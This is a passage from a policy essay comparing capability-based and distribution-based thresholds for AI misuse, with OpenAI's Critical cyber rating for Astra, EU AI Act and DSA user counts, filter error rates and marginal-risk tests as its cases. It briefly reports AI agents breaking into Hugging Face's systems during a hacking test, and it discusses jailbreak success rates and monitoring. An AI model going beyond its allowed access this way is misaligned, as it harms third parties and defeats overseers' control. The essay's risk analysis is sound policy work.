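OpenAI's cyber threshold had its first serious test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

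OpenAI was already dealing with an incident in which its AI agents, while taking a hacking test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It resumed that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), mainly because Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the safeguards described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

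The threshold did lead OpenAI to slow development and strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model, and OpenAI at first offered Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. The UK's AI Security Institute later said that its own results on the Zero Energy test network supported the rating, both for this model and for GPT-6.2 Astra. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not define in advance what those would be.

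When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals therefore need to be combined with monitoring that detects failed attempts and blocks the account.

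OpenAI says it will revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the text dates from 2023, when the highest thresholds described models that did not yet exist.

### European rules that count users

The EU's AI Act takes some account of how many people use a model. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose one if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of these concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results. One criterion is the model's reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another is the number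 of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to the services that carry content, whether a person or a model wrote it. A platform or search engine that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess how its service could contribute to risks such as illegal content and harm to elections. It must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

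Neither law measures how many people an act of misuse reaches. The number of people who can use a model measures access, and 10,000 businesses could use one for harmless work such as writing invoices. A platform's total audience measures how far a message could spread, but most fake accounts on the largest platforms have hardly any readers. The two numbers come closest to measuring reach when the model itself delivers the message, because every user is then a possible target. An example is a popular chatbot that someone has instructed to favour a political party.

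User counts are still useful because they show where a failure would affect many people. They are also harder to dispute than a judgement about whether a model provides "meaningful" help to novices. Their main weakness is that a service reaches 45 million users only after it has become hard to change.

### Two ways to misjudge the danger

A model can cross a threshold based only on skill even if it would reach too few people to do much harm. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave its High rating only to models as persuasive as a country's most effective politicians and campaigning groups, and barred the company from releasing a model that remained High after safeguards. By 2026, models had out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers, so that rule might well have blocked them. Yet few of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement talked to the chatbot, so the chatbot's average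 effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would have been about 0.04 points. Blocking a widely useful model would have sacrificed a lot to prevent such a small effect, although the tradeoff would be different for a model that argued in front of a judge.

A skill threshold can also fail to trigger when a modest model's output reaches a large audience. For example, Meta's AI tool suggested a more enticing pitch for Jeff Horwitz's fake investment, and Meta's advertising system showed his advertisements to more than 20,000 people. Writing a catchy advertisement takes far less skill than any threshold in the table, and none of the three companies has a threshold for fraud.

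OpenAI's definition of severe harm makes losses from scams easy to miss. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia take an estimated $63 billion a year, which would add up to more than $200 billion in a little over three years. That is on the scale OpenAI calls severe, but the losses build up slowly across many separate victims, unlike the sudden disasters its framework describes. AI is responsible for only an unknown share of them. A better threshold for language models would not prevent these losses, because the scammers could write their own advertisements.

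### Reasons to act on skill

A developer can measure skill before anyone outside the company uses the model, but investigators can measure reach only after something has spread. The Critical rating for Astra is the clearest example so far. If OpenAI had waited for attacks to increase, the first evidence would have been a compromised network.

Early warning matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall files that people have downloaded. Tests of skill are almost the only evidence the developer has when it decides whether to publish the weights.

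A model's skill can also increase without causing more harm while distribution is limited, then cause much more harm suddenly when the limit is removed. For example, an operation's model might be able to deceive 1,000 people a day if it could reach them, while a platform's enforcement keeps the number to 10. If the platform dismisses its investigators and the limit disappears, the harm rises a hundredfold. With a weaker model that could deceive at most 20 people a day, the harm would only double. The harm before the change is the same in both cases, so past incidents alone would give no reason to worry more about the stronger model.

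Platforms do change their safeguards. Twitter began selling its check marks, and Meta disbanded the team that policed its Chinese advertisers. A platform can reverse its policy within hours, but nobody can quickly remove a capability that thousands of people already have.

For the rarest and worst harms, incidents come too late to guide policy and too seldom to reveal the risk. Thirty years without a catastrophic biological attack would still be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of 9.5 per cent a year:

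(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

A government that relied on the record of past attacks to detect a rising risk might not detect it until an attack happened. Tests of skill are an imperfect substitute, but their results can change from one model to the next while the number of attacks stays at zero.

### Reasons to act on channels

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the main argument against relying on the model to prevent misuse. Whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. An email asking someone to check an invoice is ordinary if a supplier sends it and fraudulent if a thief does, and the wording may be identical. The email provider knows who sent the message, how many others went out and where the link leads, so it is better able than the model to tell the two emails apart.

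In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them (Amodei, 2026). This is fair for a model that runs on the developer's computers and can do something no other available model can. It is less true of ordinary persuasive writing, because a banned user can get that from a model running on a laptop.

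Restrictions also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but the task stops for businesses that connect to the model through their own software. The extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced in its own research uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

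Even an accurate filter mostly interrupts innocent users when misuse is rare. If 100 out of a million tasks are malicious, a filter that stops 90 per cent of those and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the others will block 90 malicious tasks and 9,999 legitimate ones. A stricter filter catches a few of the remaining 10 but may block thousands more people, some of whom are trying to repair the flaws that attackers want to exploit.

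Defences against the later steps of an attack work regardless of which model the misuser chose. A bank that can reverse a transfer protects a customer whether the scammer used GPT-6, an open-weight model or a script from 2015. The same is true of a software update or a DNA company that refuses a suspicious order. A new model doesn't make these defences obsolete unless it helps misusers get past them, which it might do by forging identity documents.

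But blocked misuse can move elsewhere, as scam advertisements did after Meta stopped them in Taiwan. Protecting every channel requires cooperation from thousands of companies and governments, whereas only a few developers make the most capable models. And once a contagious disease is spreading, there may be no channel that anyone can close quickly.

### When each approach fits

Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability only if other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and a well-targeted restriction is available.

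Biological weapons meet the conditions best. The potential harm is extreme, DNA screening has legal gaps, and a contagious agent could spread without further effort from the attacker. A restriction can also be narrow, because few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's policy is to filter requests for such help but exempt trusted users, so a vaccine researcher can still get it.

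For hacking, the first condition fails when the targets are neglected systems, because basic security would prevent most of those attacks. It is more likely to hold for well-protected networks, where the newest models can do things that earlier ones could not. Restrictions are hard to target, though, because attackers and defenders ask the same questions about the same flaw. OpenAI therefore restricts access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities based on who the user is, and Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview. Such limits mainly give defenders time until open-weight models catch up.

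Restrictions on models can hardly target fraud, because scammers mostly want translation, polite conversation and help with writing, and a model that refused to provide these would be of little use to anyone else. Identity checks for advertisers and pressure on payment processors have reduced particular kinds of fraud without any changes to models, so they are the better place to start.

Mass political persuasion is similar, because a persuasive argument for a covert campaign looks like one for a legal campaign. The exception is a popular chatbot whose owner wants to manipulate its users. Neither a platform's moderators nor the owner's capability threshold would prevent that, because the owner controls both the model and the channel. Outsiders would have to test what the chatbot tells people and examine the instructions it has received.

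### Added risk compared with what?

A restriction also has to prevent harm that would not happen without the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote it for open-weight models, but it applies to any release. An analyst specifies the threat, then estimates how much of it exists without the model and how well current defences cope. The analyst then estimates the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds, and asks how easily society could defend against it and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to existing studies and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

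Their test accounts for distribution, because existing defences include spam filters, moderators and banks. A model that doubles the number of phishing emails adds little risk if filters stop nearly all of them, but a lot if filters are poor.

OpenAI and Anthropic use a narrower version that compares a model with other developers' models. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, when such a comparison is a major part of a decision to go ahead.

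This comparison can justify a series of small increases that add up to a large one. If 10 developers in turn each release a model that raises a risk by 10 per cent over the previous one, every release looks minor, but the risk at the end is about 2.6 times what it was at the start:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59

Comparing models with a fixed baseline shows how far the danger has risen. OpenAI's biology threshold measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. But once every new model easily exceeds an old baseline, crossing the threshold no longer helps a developer decide which ones need stricter limits. The developer therefore also needs to compare each model with the tools already available, to show what withholding it would achieve.

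### What a combined threshold would measure

A threshold that took distribution into account would need at least a rough estimate of each factor in the harm:

harm per month ≈ users × share who misuse it × targets each one reaches × conversion rate × damage per success

Suppose a model has 10 million users, of whom 1 in 100,000 runs scams. Each of these 100 scammers reaches 20,000 people a month, 1 target in 10,000 pays, and the average loss is $5,000. Together the scammers take $1 million a month. If a company builds the same model into a service with a billion users and the other numbers stay the same, scammers take $100 million a month, although the model's skill has not changed. In practice the scammers would compete for the same victims, so the increase would be smaller. All these numbers are invented, and the share of users who run scams would be particularly hard to find out.

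OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks already partly account for how models are released and used. OpenAI's calls for a new assessment when the company changes how people can use a model, for example by publishing its weights or adding a significant feature. Anthropic's table has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned AI applies to systems that organisations rely on heavily and that can reach sensitive assets. Either company could add a review when the number of users rises sharply or when a large platform adopts the model.

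But the formula should not be the only trigger for safeguards, because it gives a low figure whenever one factor is close to zero, even if only a single platform's enforcement keeps it there. A sensible rule would require safeguards if the estimated harm passed a limit, or if skill passed a higher limit in an area where one success could be catastrophic, whatever the current reach. The first trigger would cover fraud and mass persuasion, and the second would cover biological weapons and the most serious cyberattacks.

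The harder problem is that no single organisation has all the data.

| Factor | Useful measurements | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Test scores, uplift trials | Developers, government institutes such as AISI |
| Access | Active users, bans, downloads of open-weight models | Developers, sites that host models |
| Reach | Views before removal, answered calls, delivered emails | Platforms, phone companies, email providers |
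| Conversion | Changes of opinion, victims per thousand people contacted | Researchers, banks, police |
| Payoff | Money moved, ransoms paid, restricted materials obtained | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges, DNA suppliers |

A developer can see a scammer's prompts but not the victims, while the victim's bank sees the payment and doesn't know which model wrote the messages. Linking these records would also reveal a lot about innocent people, so the organisations might share only totals, or details of accounts that one of them had already identified as fraudulent. Even then, downloaded models would leave a gap, because a download count doesn't show how many people use the files or what they use them for.

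The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, so it is better placed than most authorities to compare skill with reach. It would still need payment data from banks and police. It would also have to check what companies report, since a company can improve a measurement without solving the whole problem, as Meta did with the Japanese regulators' searches. Companies would find it much harder to prepare for random samples of advertisements or accounts that the regulator chose without warning.
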